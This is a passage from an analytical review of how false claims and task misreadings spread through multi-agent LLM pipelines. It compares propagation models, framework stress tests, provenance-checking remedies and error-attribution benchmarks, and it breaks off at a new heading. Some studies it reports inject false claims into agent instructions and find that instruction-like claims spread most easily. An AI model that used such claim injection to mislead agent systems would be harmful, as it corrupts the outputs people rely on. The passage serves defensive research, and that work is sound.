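| Star, the coordinator | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Mesh, any agent | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.42 |

Only the mesh meets the criterion, and even there the number of affected agents levels off at about 1.6 out of five. The coordinator's error spreads to more agents before it fades. A writing pipeline may run for only one or two rounds, so this early spread could be enough to ruin an article.

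The criterion is of little use for one-way pipelines because *ρ*(*A*) is 0, so it never predicts growth, however readily each agent accepts the previous agent's output. Yet when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a five-agent chain, *β* was 0.92 and the claim reached 92 percent of the agents. Yu and colleagues prove for their own linear model that propagation in a graph without loops ends after as many steps as there are in the graph's longest path. It ends because there are no more agents to reach, and by then the last one may have written the article. In a single pass with *β* at 0.92, a claim would reach the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72.

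In layouts with loops, the criterion was almost always met because the fitted *δ* was so low (0 for the star and 0.025 for the mesh) that nearly any value of *β* would have met it. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

The model closely matched the observed spread, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. The agents were passing on a meaningless code word, and the team fitted two parameters to four data points for each layout. When the team fitted the model to runs with meaningful false claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

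### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each. They introduced a false claim and tracked where it spread.

The first weakness is called cascade amplification, in which a small error spreads through the whole system. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the false claim, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2 percent did. Several of these systems included a reviewer, but the claim still spread. However, the claim was in the first agent's own instructions, which models normally follow. In a later experiment, plainly worded false claims in ordinary messages rarely reached the final output. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but together they suggest that a claim spreads more easily when it looks like an instruction. When a coordinator misreads the task,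 its helpers receive the misreading as an instruction.

The second weakness, topological sensitivity, is that the spread depends on where the error starts. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started with the coordinator reached all the agents. A claim that started with a helper reached an average of 15.9 percent of agents in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. These averages are surprisingly low, since the helper alone makes up 25 percent of a four-agent group. Either the helper often didn't adopt the claim, or the researchers counted in some other way. The gap between coordinator and helper may therefore reflect how readily each adopts a claim as well as how far the claim spreads afterwards.

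The gap also shows a limitation of the model, which uses the same *β* for every arrow. With *δ* at 0, a helper's error should eventually reach everyone in a star, but it mostly didn't, presumably because a coordinator is more critical of a helper's report than a helper is of the coordinator's instructions.

The evidence for the third weakness, consensus inertia, is thinner. Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to reverse as agents build on it. They measured how many rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before a correction, and found 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures indicate how much work agents might have to redo, but a later correction will almost inevitably follow more contaminated work, so the increase doesn't show whether agents resisted the correction.

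### A record of where each claim came from

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents that records which message each claim came from. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with the claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender for rewriting.

How the program handles the remaining claims depends on its mode. In the fastest mode, it labels them as uncertain and passes them on. In the middle mode, it checks those from influential agents such as coordinators, and in the strictest, it checks them all. For the checks, it uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and a knowledge base the team built.

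The tests covered one chain, one star and one mesh framework. Each attempted 60 tasks in data analysis, mathematics and school science, with three versions of a false claim and two runs of each combination, for a total of 1,080 runs per mode across the three frameworks. None of the tasks involved writing a long article. Token counts in the table are averages for runs that produced a usable result without the false claim. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

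| Protection | False claim kept out of the final output | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Claim record, fastest mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Claim record, middle mode | 93% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Claim record, strictest mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

The paper reports that the remedy prevented final infection in at least 89 percent of runs. That figure is the average for the fastest mode, where results ranged from 58.3 percent for one version of the claim in LangGraph to 100 percent for several combinations elsewhere. A third of the runs used the plainly worded claim, which rarely succeeded even without protection. Excluding those runs lowers the average to about 86 percent for the fastest mode and about 6 percent for self-review, so the record's advantage over self-review is larger.

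Detecting false claims helped little when the program could not block them or send them back. With detection alone, the false claim stayed out of the output in 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent with no protection.

The record would probably do less against a misreading. If the agents took *Vultures 1* for a bird, the external checks would confirm their accurate claims about birds. The program also records claims about the task, so it could in principle flag "the topic is a bird", but the title alone neither supports nor contradicts that claim. If the program confirmed it anyway, it would treat a later agent's correct statement that the topic is an album as a contradiction and send it back. The record could still show afterwards which agent first introduced the misreading.

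### More links and more agreement

Adding links to a network exposes more agents to an error. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested this with six copies of grok-4.3 and one false claim. When each agent had two, four or five neighbors, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 neighbors, respectively, adopted the claim directly from its source. In each case, this was one third of the neighbors exposed to it.

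That constant share comes from the experiment's design. Each agent had its own source, and the instructions stated how reliable that source and other agents' reports were. The model followed these ratings in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six private sources were rated less reliable than the false report. The experiment therefore shows how exposure adds up, but not how readily agents believe false reports.

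Links also let agents compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs to hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right at least 90 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the agents make mistakes independently. If they share a misreading, as STORM's simulated interviewers could, more links spread the error without bringing in better answers.

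The layout alone is often a poor predictor of spread. *ValueFlow* (2026), which follows how a change in one agent's values affects the others, reports that a prediction based on simple properties of the graph explained only about 12 percent of the variation in spread. In star layouts, the prediction tended to be in the wrong direction. Yu and colleagues did better by also measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate from the initial error.

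Still, with the same model, an error can reduce accuracy much more in one layout than in another. In one of Yu's tests, an error in the shared input reduced accuracy from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a system where agents gave each other a fixed number of rounds of feedback.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes furthest in rejecting the idea that the arrangement of agents matters. He measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after receiving another agent's opinion. The models sometimes moved away from that opinion, or past both opinions to a more extreme one, whereas classical theories of consensus assume that people or machines move towards an average of the opinions they receive.

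Dhayalkar used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. For four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims whatever the layout, because confidence drifted upward slightly in each exchange. If every round raises the average confidence in a claim by 0.01, an average that starts at 0.20 reaches 1 after 80 rounds, with no new evidence.

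These were simulations of long discussions between models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most writing pipelines have few rounds for such a drift to build up. The result also concerns networks in which every agent eventually hears the others' opinions. In a pipeline, the layout determines which agents see a claim, while the model and the wording largely determine whether they adopt it. But the drift is another reason to distrust agreement. Ten agents that all call the topic a bird after discussing it may have less evidence between them than two that looked it up separately.

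### Independent and coordinated agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. Centralized agents report to a coordinator, decentralized agents debate with one another, and hybrid systems combine a coordinator with some direct discussion. The comparison covered six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming, and used models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

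The paper is best known for its error amplification figures, which range from 4.4 for centralized systems to 17.2 for independent ones. Kim and colleagues define these as a measure of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs, but they are easy to misread as the number of errors each original error produces. The last column below instead compares each arrangement's task failure rate, calculated from the published success rates.

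| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues themselves estimate that independent agents failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. By either calculation, independent agents failed somewhat more often, but far less than 17 times as often.

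The definition is also hard to reconcile with the highest figure. Kim and colleagues report no coordination failures among independent agents, which have nothing to coordinate, yet they attribute the most extra work from such failures to these agents. In their statistical model of performance, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for other measures.

They attribute the lower figure for centralized systems to the coordinator checking the helpers' work before combining it. This explanation is plausible and has some support in the logs, where agents left out information they needed in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases in the baseline but in 8.3 percent with a coordinator.

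A coordinator's effect on the final result depended heavily on the task. Compared with a single agent, centralized systems scored 80.8 percent higher on financial analysis, where helpers could research separate parts of a question, and 50.3 percent lower on a planning game where each step depended on the one before. Research for an article is probably closer to the financial tasks, but the coordinator has to know what the article is about to divide it into useful parts.

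### When the coordinator has misread the task

None of these studies tested whether helpers can correct a coordinator that has misread an ambiguous request. The available evidence suggests that a coordinator offers little protection in that case and may make things worse.

A coordinator can check a helper's work only against its own reading of the task. If it misreads *Vultures 1* as a bird, it might assign one helper to research the bird's diet and another its conservation. If a helper then returns reviews of a hip-hop album, the helper appears to have made a mistake, and the coordinator may discard the only evidence of its error. In Xie's star-shaped systems, claims from helpers rarely spread. This was useful when the claims were false, but the experiment gives no evidence that a coordinator would be more likely to accept a helper's correct objection.

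*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18 to 29 percent of the failures it studied to coordinators or planners, often because they divided the task wrongly or chose the wrong agent. In hand-designed systems, failures clustered in the early steps, when the coordinator plans and assigns the work.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,702 runs with coordination failures. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, hierarchy or method of combining answers chose poorly, failed to resolve a conflict or amplified an error. In 219 runs, the final choice was wrong even though the agents had provided usable signals. Both counts suggest that a coordinator can overlook or override better information from its helpers, but neither shows how often coordinators fail overall.

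Independent agents did worst in Kim's comparison. But if each one receives the user's original request, they may disagree about the topic and so expose a misreading, as independent interviews could. Kim's independent systems would only have joined the answers together. If that produced an article about both a bird and an album, it would also be a failure, but a reader would notice at once.

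## How often misreadings occur and how often they spread

The most direct evidence on how often a writing pipeline misreads its topic comes from the comparison in which STORM mistook an album for a bird, but that comparison covers only 20 topics. Larger studies count related errors, such as searches that stray from the request or agents that ignore instructions. Most of their percentages are shares of steps or of failures, so they don't give the share of articles that end up on the wrong subject, though some set rough limits on it.

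### One known case in 20 topics

Two of the ten volunteers read each pair of articles, which gave Gu and colleagues 40 judgments. The volunteers preferred RAPID's article in 27 of them and STORM's in 13. They also scored each article from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

| Quality | STORM | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Organization | 3.80 | 4.03 |
| Relevance | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Coverage | 4.05 | 4.15 |

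Gu's team names one misread topic from the volunteers' feedback, but introduces it with "for example," so there may have been others. If it was the only one, STORM misread 1 topic in 20, or 5 percent. The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Two misread topics would give a rate of 10 percent (with an interval of 1 to 32), and three would give 15 percent (3 to 38).

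The relevance scores give some idea of how many others there could have been. On the volunteers' scale, a 1 means that the article is off topic. Suppose STORM's articles would otherwise have matched RAPID's average of 4.25. One article that drops to 1 lowers the average over 20 topics by

(4.25 − 1) / 20 ≈ 0.16

The gap was 0.50, so the album explains only about a third of it. Three misread topics would explain nearly all of it, but Gu and colleagues would probably have mentioned STORM writing about the wrong subject three times in 20. The rest more likely comes from irrelevant digressions like those Wikipedia editors found in STORM's earlier articles.

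The comparison can't show that RAPID misreads topics less often than STORM. Even if RAPID read all 20 topics correctly, the confidence interval for its true misreading rate would extend to about 17 percent.

The rate also depends on the topics. Gu's team started with the 100 most-edited Wikipedia articles of each month of 2024 and kept those that an automatic check rated good enough. Such a list favors people and events in the news. A list of albums and bands would presumably contain more titles like *Vultures 1*, and a list of chemical elements fewer.

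If STORM also got the subject right in all 20 articles that Wikipedia editors reviewed for Shao and colleagues, it misread one topic in 40, or 2.5 percent, with an interval of about 0.1 to 13 percent. The two groups of articles covered different topics and may have come from different models, so the figure is rough.

All these estimates concern misreadings that survived to the finished article. If STORM sometimes misread a title and then recovered during its research, the volunteers could not have known. The rate they could observe is a product:

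P(misread article) = P(early misreading) × P(the misreading survives)

If 5 percent of runs misread the task early and none recover, 5 percent of final outputs have the misreading. The final rate is the same if 20 percent misread the task early and three quarters of those recover. The album shows that a misreading can spread through a whole pipeline, but one case is almost no evidence of how often misreadings spread once they occur.

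### What the automatic scores add

Gu and colleagues also had every system write articles on 100 topics with each of three models. Prometheus, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored the articles on the same scale the volunteers used. Its relevance scores differed much less than the volunteers' did.

| Model that wrote the articles | STORM | RAPID | Misread share that would explain the gap | Highest possible misread share for STORM |
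|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 4.49 | 4.69 | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.61 | 4.73 | 3.2% | 9.8% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, and both assume that a misread article scores 1. The fourth column assumes that STORM's other articles match RAPID's average. The last column assumes that they all score a perfect 5, which allows for the most misread articles.

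These limits are tighter than the interval from the human comparison, but they hold only if the scorer detects misread articles. Prometheus would have to identify *Vultures 1* as an album to give an article about birds a score of 1. A small model could easily make the same mistake as STORM and give the article a 5.

The relevance scores may be unreliable in general. On 20 articles, their correlation with the human scores was only 0.31, the lowest of the four qualities (the highest was 0.58, for interest). This means that one set of scores accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in the other. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.15 to 0.66, so there may be no relationship.

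The scorer may also favor shorter articles that make fewer claims, since they have fewer opportunities to digress. With GPT-4o, the highest relevance score, 4.86, went to a simple baseline that searches once and writes from the results. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because its articles made less than a third as many claims as RAPID's.

### How DeepHalluBench counts errors

Much more data comes from DeepHalluBench, the set of 100 questions on which Zhan and colleagues also observed the Anchor Effect. They gave the questions to six deep research agents, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen), xAI (Grok) and Salesforce. Most of these companies don't release logs, so the team reconstructed each run from the plans, searches and summaries that the agent displayed on its web page.

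They then split each run into small units. An action is a single planned step, such as a search. A claim is a single statement in a summary or in the final report. A restriction is a single condition in the user's question. A set of programs and language models checked the units for four kinds of hallucination, whose initials give the taxonomy its name, PING:

- **P**ropagation: an action builds on an earlier hallucinated claim.
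- **I**ntent: an action departs from what the user wanted, or no action addresses one of the user's restrictions.
- **N**oise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant material and then overlooks it.
- **G**rounding: a claim has no support in the retrieved documents, or cites a document that doesn't support it.

Three of the scores are simple shares:

*H*(P) = propagated actions / all actions

*H*(I) = deviating actions / all actions + neglected restrictions / all restrictions

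*H*(G) = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

The noise score is more complicated. It ranks the clusters of retrieved passages by relevance to the question and adds a penalty for each cluster that the agent ignores:

penalty = size of the cluster × number of less relevant clusters used / rank of the cluster

If an agent ignores the second most relevant cluster, which has three passages, but uses four less relevant clusters, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. *H*(N) is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total.

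*H*(I) is hard to interpret because it adds shares of two different things. Zhan and colleagues report the two parts separately. The table leaves out the noise scores, which are not shares of anything countable. Grok's web page did not show Grok's plans.

| Agent | Deviating actions | Neglected restrictions | Propagated actions | Fabricated or misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 22.0% |
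| OpenAI | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 22.1% |
| Perplexity | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 22.8% |
| Salesforce | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% |
| Grok | – | – | – | 27.7% |

On these questions, the agents seldom took a step in the wrong direction. They far more often overlooked part of the question, a kind of intent error that rarely put a whole report on the wrong subject. At least a fifth of their claims also had a problem with the evidence.

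### From shares of actions to whole reports

The 3.9 percent rate is the share of actions that deviated, not the share of reports that misread the question. Zhan's team checked 20 other runs by hand, and these had about 155 actions each. If the benchmark runs were as long, OpenAI's agent took about six deviating actions per run and Gemini fewer than one.

An average like this could come from six stray searches in every run that do little harm, or from four runs that are about the wrong subject from beginning to end and 96 that have no stray searches. The second pattern is the extreme case, so if the runs were of similar length and the checking model recognized every deviating action, at most about 4 of OpenAI's 100 runs could have been on the wrong subject throughout, and probably none of Gemini's.

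This is better evidence than the album example that complete misreadings are rare, at least for these agents and questions. It is weaker evidence about short titles like *Vultures 1*, which give fewer clues to the subject than a question with several restrictions.

Neglected restrictions convert differently. Suppose a question has five restrictions and the agent neglects each one independently. At Gemini's rate of 18.8 percent, the share of runs that neglect at least one is

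1 − (1 − 0.188)⁵ ≈ 0.65

At OpenAI's rate of 4.2 percent, the chance of neglect occurring at least once in five independent opportunities is about 19 percent. The number five is invented, and instances of neglect are unlikely to be independent, but a per-report rate can be several times the published one.

To find questions that provoke errors, Zhan and colleagues collected 322 candidates from three existing test sets and had two open-source agents attempt all of them. From each set, they kept the 25 questions on which these agents had the highest average hallucination scores. They then made 25 more questions that have no answer by changing a detail, such as a date, in solvable ones.

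The published rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, but it isn't clear by how much. The team selected questions by the average of their four PING scores. Among the six agents they tested later, the noise score ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, while the propagation score stayed below 0.02. If the two agents used for selection were similar, noise influenced the choice much more than propagation did, so the selection may have raised the propagation rate only slightly. The same may be true of the rate of deviating actions, which were also rare.

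Half of the questions, including all the unanswerable ones, ask for a short answer instead of a report. Intent errors were generally more common on these short-answer questions. An encyclopedia article is more like a report, which is another reason to expect lower rates in a writing pipeline with a clear topic.

Two annotators reviewed the 20 extra runs, which the team used to correct its evaluation prompts over three rounds. In the last round, the annotators still found minor discrepancies in about 4 percent of the units in these same runs. Some discrepancies concerned how the text was split up, so the share of wrong labels may be lower. But 4 percent is as large as the highest rate of deviating actions in the table, so differences of one or two percentage points between agents may not be meaningful.

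### Why a spreading misreading may not count as propagation

Zhan and colleagues describe propagation as relatively rare, but their definition requires an earlier claim that was itself a hallucination, so their rates do not measure how often other kinds of error spread.

A misreading could spread through a whole run and leave the propagation rate at zero. Suppose a user wants information about the album "Vultures", but the pipeline researches the birds. The claim that vultures have extremely acidic stomachs is true and has a source, so a later search for diseases that the acid kills doesn't build on a hallucinated claim. The checking model should label that search as deviating instead.

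The propagation rate also leaves out claims, because it counts only planned actions. If an agent invents a figure early on and repeats it in the final report without basing any search on it, the repetition doesn't raise the rate. The team looked at such carried-over claims separately, for the three agents that displayed enough of their intermediate work.

### Early errors and late errors

Zhan and colleagues linked a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim implied the later one or a later action relied on it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run.

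The figure sounds high, since an even spread would put 33 percent in each third. But an early error has more of the run ahead of it and so has more chances to lead to another error. Let *t* be the point at which an error occurs, from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. If errors occur evenly and the chance of leading to another one is proportional to the remaining time, 1 − *t*, the share of source errors in the first third is

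∫₀^(1/3) (1 − *t*) d*t* / ∫₀¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (5/18) / (1/2) ≈ 0.56

Timing alone would produce a figure close to 57 percent. Early errors lead to more later ones, but these data don't show that, at each step, agents are more likely to build on an early error than on a later one. For Salesforce's agent, fewer of the source errors came early, and more than 40 percent of errors came in the last third.

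A newer study seems to find the opposite, that most errors begin with the last agent. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 tasks that call for a long report with citations. In each system, searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

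For each task, the team compared up to ten sentences per agent with the input that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the input didn't support it, if it relied on input without a citation, or if it lost any citations it should have carried forward. In a second analysis, they traced faulty sentences from the final reports back to the agent responsible.

| System | Agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
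|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | – |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | – |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | – |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | – |
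| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100.0% |

Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the results of a query together, which may explain why it did much worse than the searchers in the other two systems.

In AI-Q, the researcher's share of sentences with mistakes was more than twice the orchestrator's, yet Hirsch's team traced most of the final report's errors to the orchestrator. One reason is that the team started with the agent that wrote the final sentence and moved back only if that agent's work passed the test. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, the team would attribute the error to the orchestrator without tracing it back to the researcher.

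Zhan's team, in contrast, traced each chain of errors to its earliest source. Each method is therefore biased toward the stage of the process where it finds the most errors, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

The two systems also differ in the kinds of errors they make. The errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced into the final reports were about 70 percent citation problems and 30 percent unsupported claims. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model throughout, 95 percent were unsupported claims. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability matters more here than how the agents are arranged, though they didn't test this by swapping the models.

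In these studies, the closest measure of how often a mistake reaches the finished report is the share of final errors that did not start with the orchestrator. That share was about 15 percent in AI-Q, 47 percent in MS-Agent and zero in TrajectoryKit. In one example, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on faithfully. These shares are probably too low because the search for each error's origin stops at the last agent at fault. GPT-5 mini made the judgments, and it agreed with human annotators on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

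None of this would reveal a misread topic, because the test scores each agent as if its input were correct. If AI-Q's planner mistook the album for a bird, every later agent could still get a perfect score.

### Ignored instructions in other kinds of work

Other studies count failures to follow the task, but their tasks are quite different from writing articles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. They read 150 runs to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, then used OpenAI's o1 model to label the full set.

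Three of the 14 kinds of failure resemble a misreading, and together they make up 26 percent of cases. Agents ignored part of the task specification in 11.8 percent of cases, drifted away from the task in 7.4 percent, and went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification in 6.8 percent.

These 14 figures must be shares of all the failures that o1 labeled, not percentages of runs, because they add up to 100 percent and a run can have several failures or none. The paper nevertheless describes them as the prevalence of each failure in the 1,642 runs. Converting them to rates per run would require the average number of failures in a run. If that average were two, for example, there would be about 24 ignored specifications per 100 runs.

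The labels also cover errors other than getting the topic wrong. In one of Cemri's examples, a user asks for a version of the word game Wordle that picks a new word each day without a fixed word bank. ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, produces a Wordle game but ignores this requirement and uses a fixed list of words.

A programming or mathematics problem normally states everything the agents need, so they have less reason to ask for clarification than someone who receives only a title. The low share for missing clarification therefore doesn't mean that the agents usually asked.

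o1's annotations were fairly accurate when checked against human labels. About 83 percent of the failures it reported were correct, and it found 77 percent of those that people had found. The share of failures caused by specification problems also changed little between versions of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a figure of 41.8 percent from an earlier version, based on a little over 200 runs, and the corresponding group makes up about 44 percent in the later version. However, most of the runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the proportions may differ for current models.

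In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed (about 11 percent), a manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, which is a closer match to a misread topic. This figure again covers only failures, so the rate among all runs must be lower unless every run failed.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 runs, 443 of them with a hallucination that led to a wrong answer. In 30 of the 443, an agent set itself subgoals that didn't fit the task, and in 18 it wrote an inaccurate search query. Together these make up almost 11 percent of the 443, but that share doesn't estimate how often such errors occur, because the team deliberately balanced the collection across types of error. They also removed runs on which four models agreed about whether and where the error occurred, so the obvious cases are missing.

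The tasks covered factual questions, science, mathematics, assistant tasks and the use of software tools, but none involved writing a long article. The collection is more useful for testing how well a model can locate the step where a run went wrong. Liu and colleagues define that step as the earliest one whose correction would turn the wrong answer into a right one. By this definition, the step in STORM's run would be the call where the model first mistook *Vultures 1* for a bird, however many mistakes came later.

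The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1 percent of the runs with a hallucination. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on planning errors, at 31.3 percent. Among retrieval errors, all six models compared in detail had the most trouble with wrong search queries. Liu and colleagues suggest that an error in what the agent set out to find is easily confused with the steps that follow from it. GPT-5's accuracy was also lower on longer runs, falling from 40.3 percent for runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent for runs of eleven or more.

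These results cast some doubt on every estimate that uses a model to identify where an error started, including parts of Zhan's analysis and Hirsch's. People also found the task difficult. Liu's annotators agreed on the responsible step in about 78 percent of cases before they discussed their disagreements. If a model tends to miss early misreadings and attribute the errors to later steps, published figures for how often the first stage was at fault will be too low.

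### Recent research agents

Studies of newer agents describe other problems more often than misread topics. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and professional tasks, reports three recurring failures. Some agents used current information when the question specified an earlier date. Some covered the broad topic but left out details the user had requested. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes stopped to ask a question and never produced a report, because the test had no user to reply.

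A writing pipeline with nobody to answer its questions may likewise deliver nothing. This failure differs from delivering an article about birds, and the user will notice it immediately.

*AlphaEval* (2026) analyzed about 130 results from agents on professional tasks. On technology research, the most common failure was finding the right area but not the specific papers that the task required. One case falls between a factual error and a misreading. The task was about the latest funding round of Harvey AI, a legal technology company, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the figures for an earlier round, so every figure in the answer was wrong for the question.

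These reports suggest that capable agents seldom mistake the whole subject of a detailed request. They are weaker evidence about short, ambiguous titles, and a misreading can go uncounted if the researchers have no category for it. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists failure to understand requirements among the errors that appear mainly at the start of a run. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to sort each run into one of five classes: success, missing information, stopping too early, getting lost in irrelevant pages, and ineffective queries. An agent that searched for vultures when the question was about an album would probably fall under missing information or ineffective queries, along with agents that had understood the question.

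## How a misreading can be prevented or caught

STORM chose its perspectives for *Vultures 1* before it had searched the web, so the simplest remedy is to search first. A pipeline can also ask the user what the request means, or show them a plan before the research begins. Later in the run, it can compare its work with the original request, although by then it may have to discard some of it. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, but mostly on requests whose topic was clear.

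### Searching before planning

Gu and colleagues designed RAPID to start by searching for the title alone. If *t* is the topic, RAPID's first four steps are:

1. *S* = Search(*t*). A search engine returns its top five results for the title.
2. *I* = LLM(*t*, *S*). The model reads the results, considers whether the title is ambiguous, and writes an introduction to the topic of at most three sentences.
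3. (*T*, *O*) = Retrieve(*t*, *I*, *C*). A program compares the title and introduction with *C*, a collection of about 2.6 million Wikipedia outlines, and returns similar topics *T* with their outlines *O*.
4. *O*₁ = LLM(*t*, *I*, *T*, *O*). The model writes a first outline, using the retrieved ones as examples.

(The published formula for the last step uses the raw search results instead of *I*, but the printed prompt uses the introduction.) The model then breaks the outline into single aspects of the topic and turns them into search queries. After seeing the titles of the pages they return, it can add or delete sections.

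Gu's team write that RAPID avoids STORM's mistake, but they don't print its output for the album. The table below is therefore a reconstruction.

| Step | Probable output for *Vultures 1* |
|---|---|
| Search for the title | Reviews, news stories and a streaming page about the album |
| Introduction | "*Vultures 1* is a 2024 hip-hop album by ¥$, the duo of Kanye West and Ty Dolla Sign." |
| Similar topics | Other hip-hop albums, with headings such as "Track listing" and "Critical reception" |
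| First outline | Background, recording, track listing, reception |
| Further queries | "Vultures 1 guest artists", "Vultures 1 chart positions" |

The introduction matters in both the third and fourth steps. With the title alone, the program might have retrieved outlines of articles about vulture species. The printed prompts for later steps leave out the introduction but contain the title and usually the outline or something derived from it. A wrong introduction would therefore affect the rest of the article through the outline, much as STORM's perspectives did.

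Gu's team scored each outline by comparing its section titles with those of the corresponding human-written Wikipedia article. F1 combines the share of the article's titles that appear in the outline with the share of the outline's titles that appear in the article. The table includes a baseline that searches for the topic once and writes an outline from the results.

| Model | One search, then an outline | STORM | RAPID |
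|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.28 | 5.19 | 17.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.82 | 6.56 | 16.07 |
| Qwen-Max | 5.48 | 4.94 | 10.86 |

RAPID's outlines are clearly closer to Wikipedia's than STORM's are, but misreadings can't explain much of the gap. If a misread topic scored 0 and STORM's other outlines were as good as RAPID's, STORM with GPT-4o would have to misread 1 − 5.19 / 17.52 = 70 percent of its topics to produce this gap. The baseline also searches before it outlines, yet it scores only about one point more than STORM. Most of RAPID's lead probably comes from the example outlines. A model given the outlines of several album articles will write "Track listing" instead of "Songs", which scores higher under string matching.

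The writing plan, which determines the order of the sections, was the only part of RAPID that Gu and colleagues removed in a separate test. Without it, the organization score fell from 4.61 to 4.47 out of 5, and the relevance score stayed at 4.73. They did not test RAPID without the first search or the introduction, so they did not measure the effect of disambiguation alone.

It at least takes only one search and one model call. RAPID as a whole needed about 31 calls and 127 seconds per article, compared with 88 calls and 163 seconds for STORM, mainly because RAPID has no simulated interviews.

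However, a search for the title may return pages about a different subject from the one the user wants. A search for "Mercury" returns the same pages whether the user means the planet, the metal or the Roman god, so the results give no evidence of which one the user meant. If all five results are about the planet, RAPID will introduce the planet, and a user who wanted the god will get the wrong article. The same could happen with an album released yesterday or a company's internal project, because the search engine may have no pages about it and instead return pages about, for example, a bird with the same name.

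The prompt for the introduction includes an instruction to check for ambiguity and instructions for what to write if the topic is clear, but none for an ambiguous topic. It also requires the model to output only the introduction. A model that detects three meanings of "Mercury" therefore has to choose one or write an introduction that mixes them.

### Asking the user

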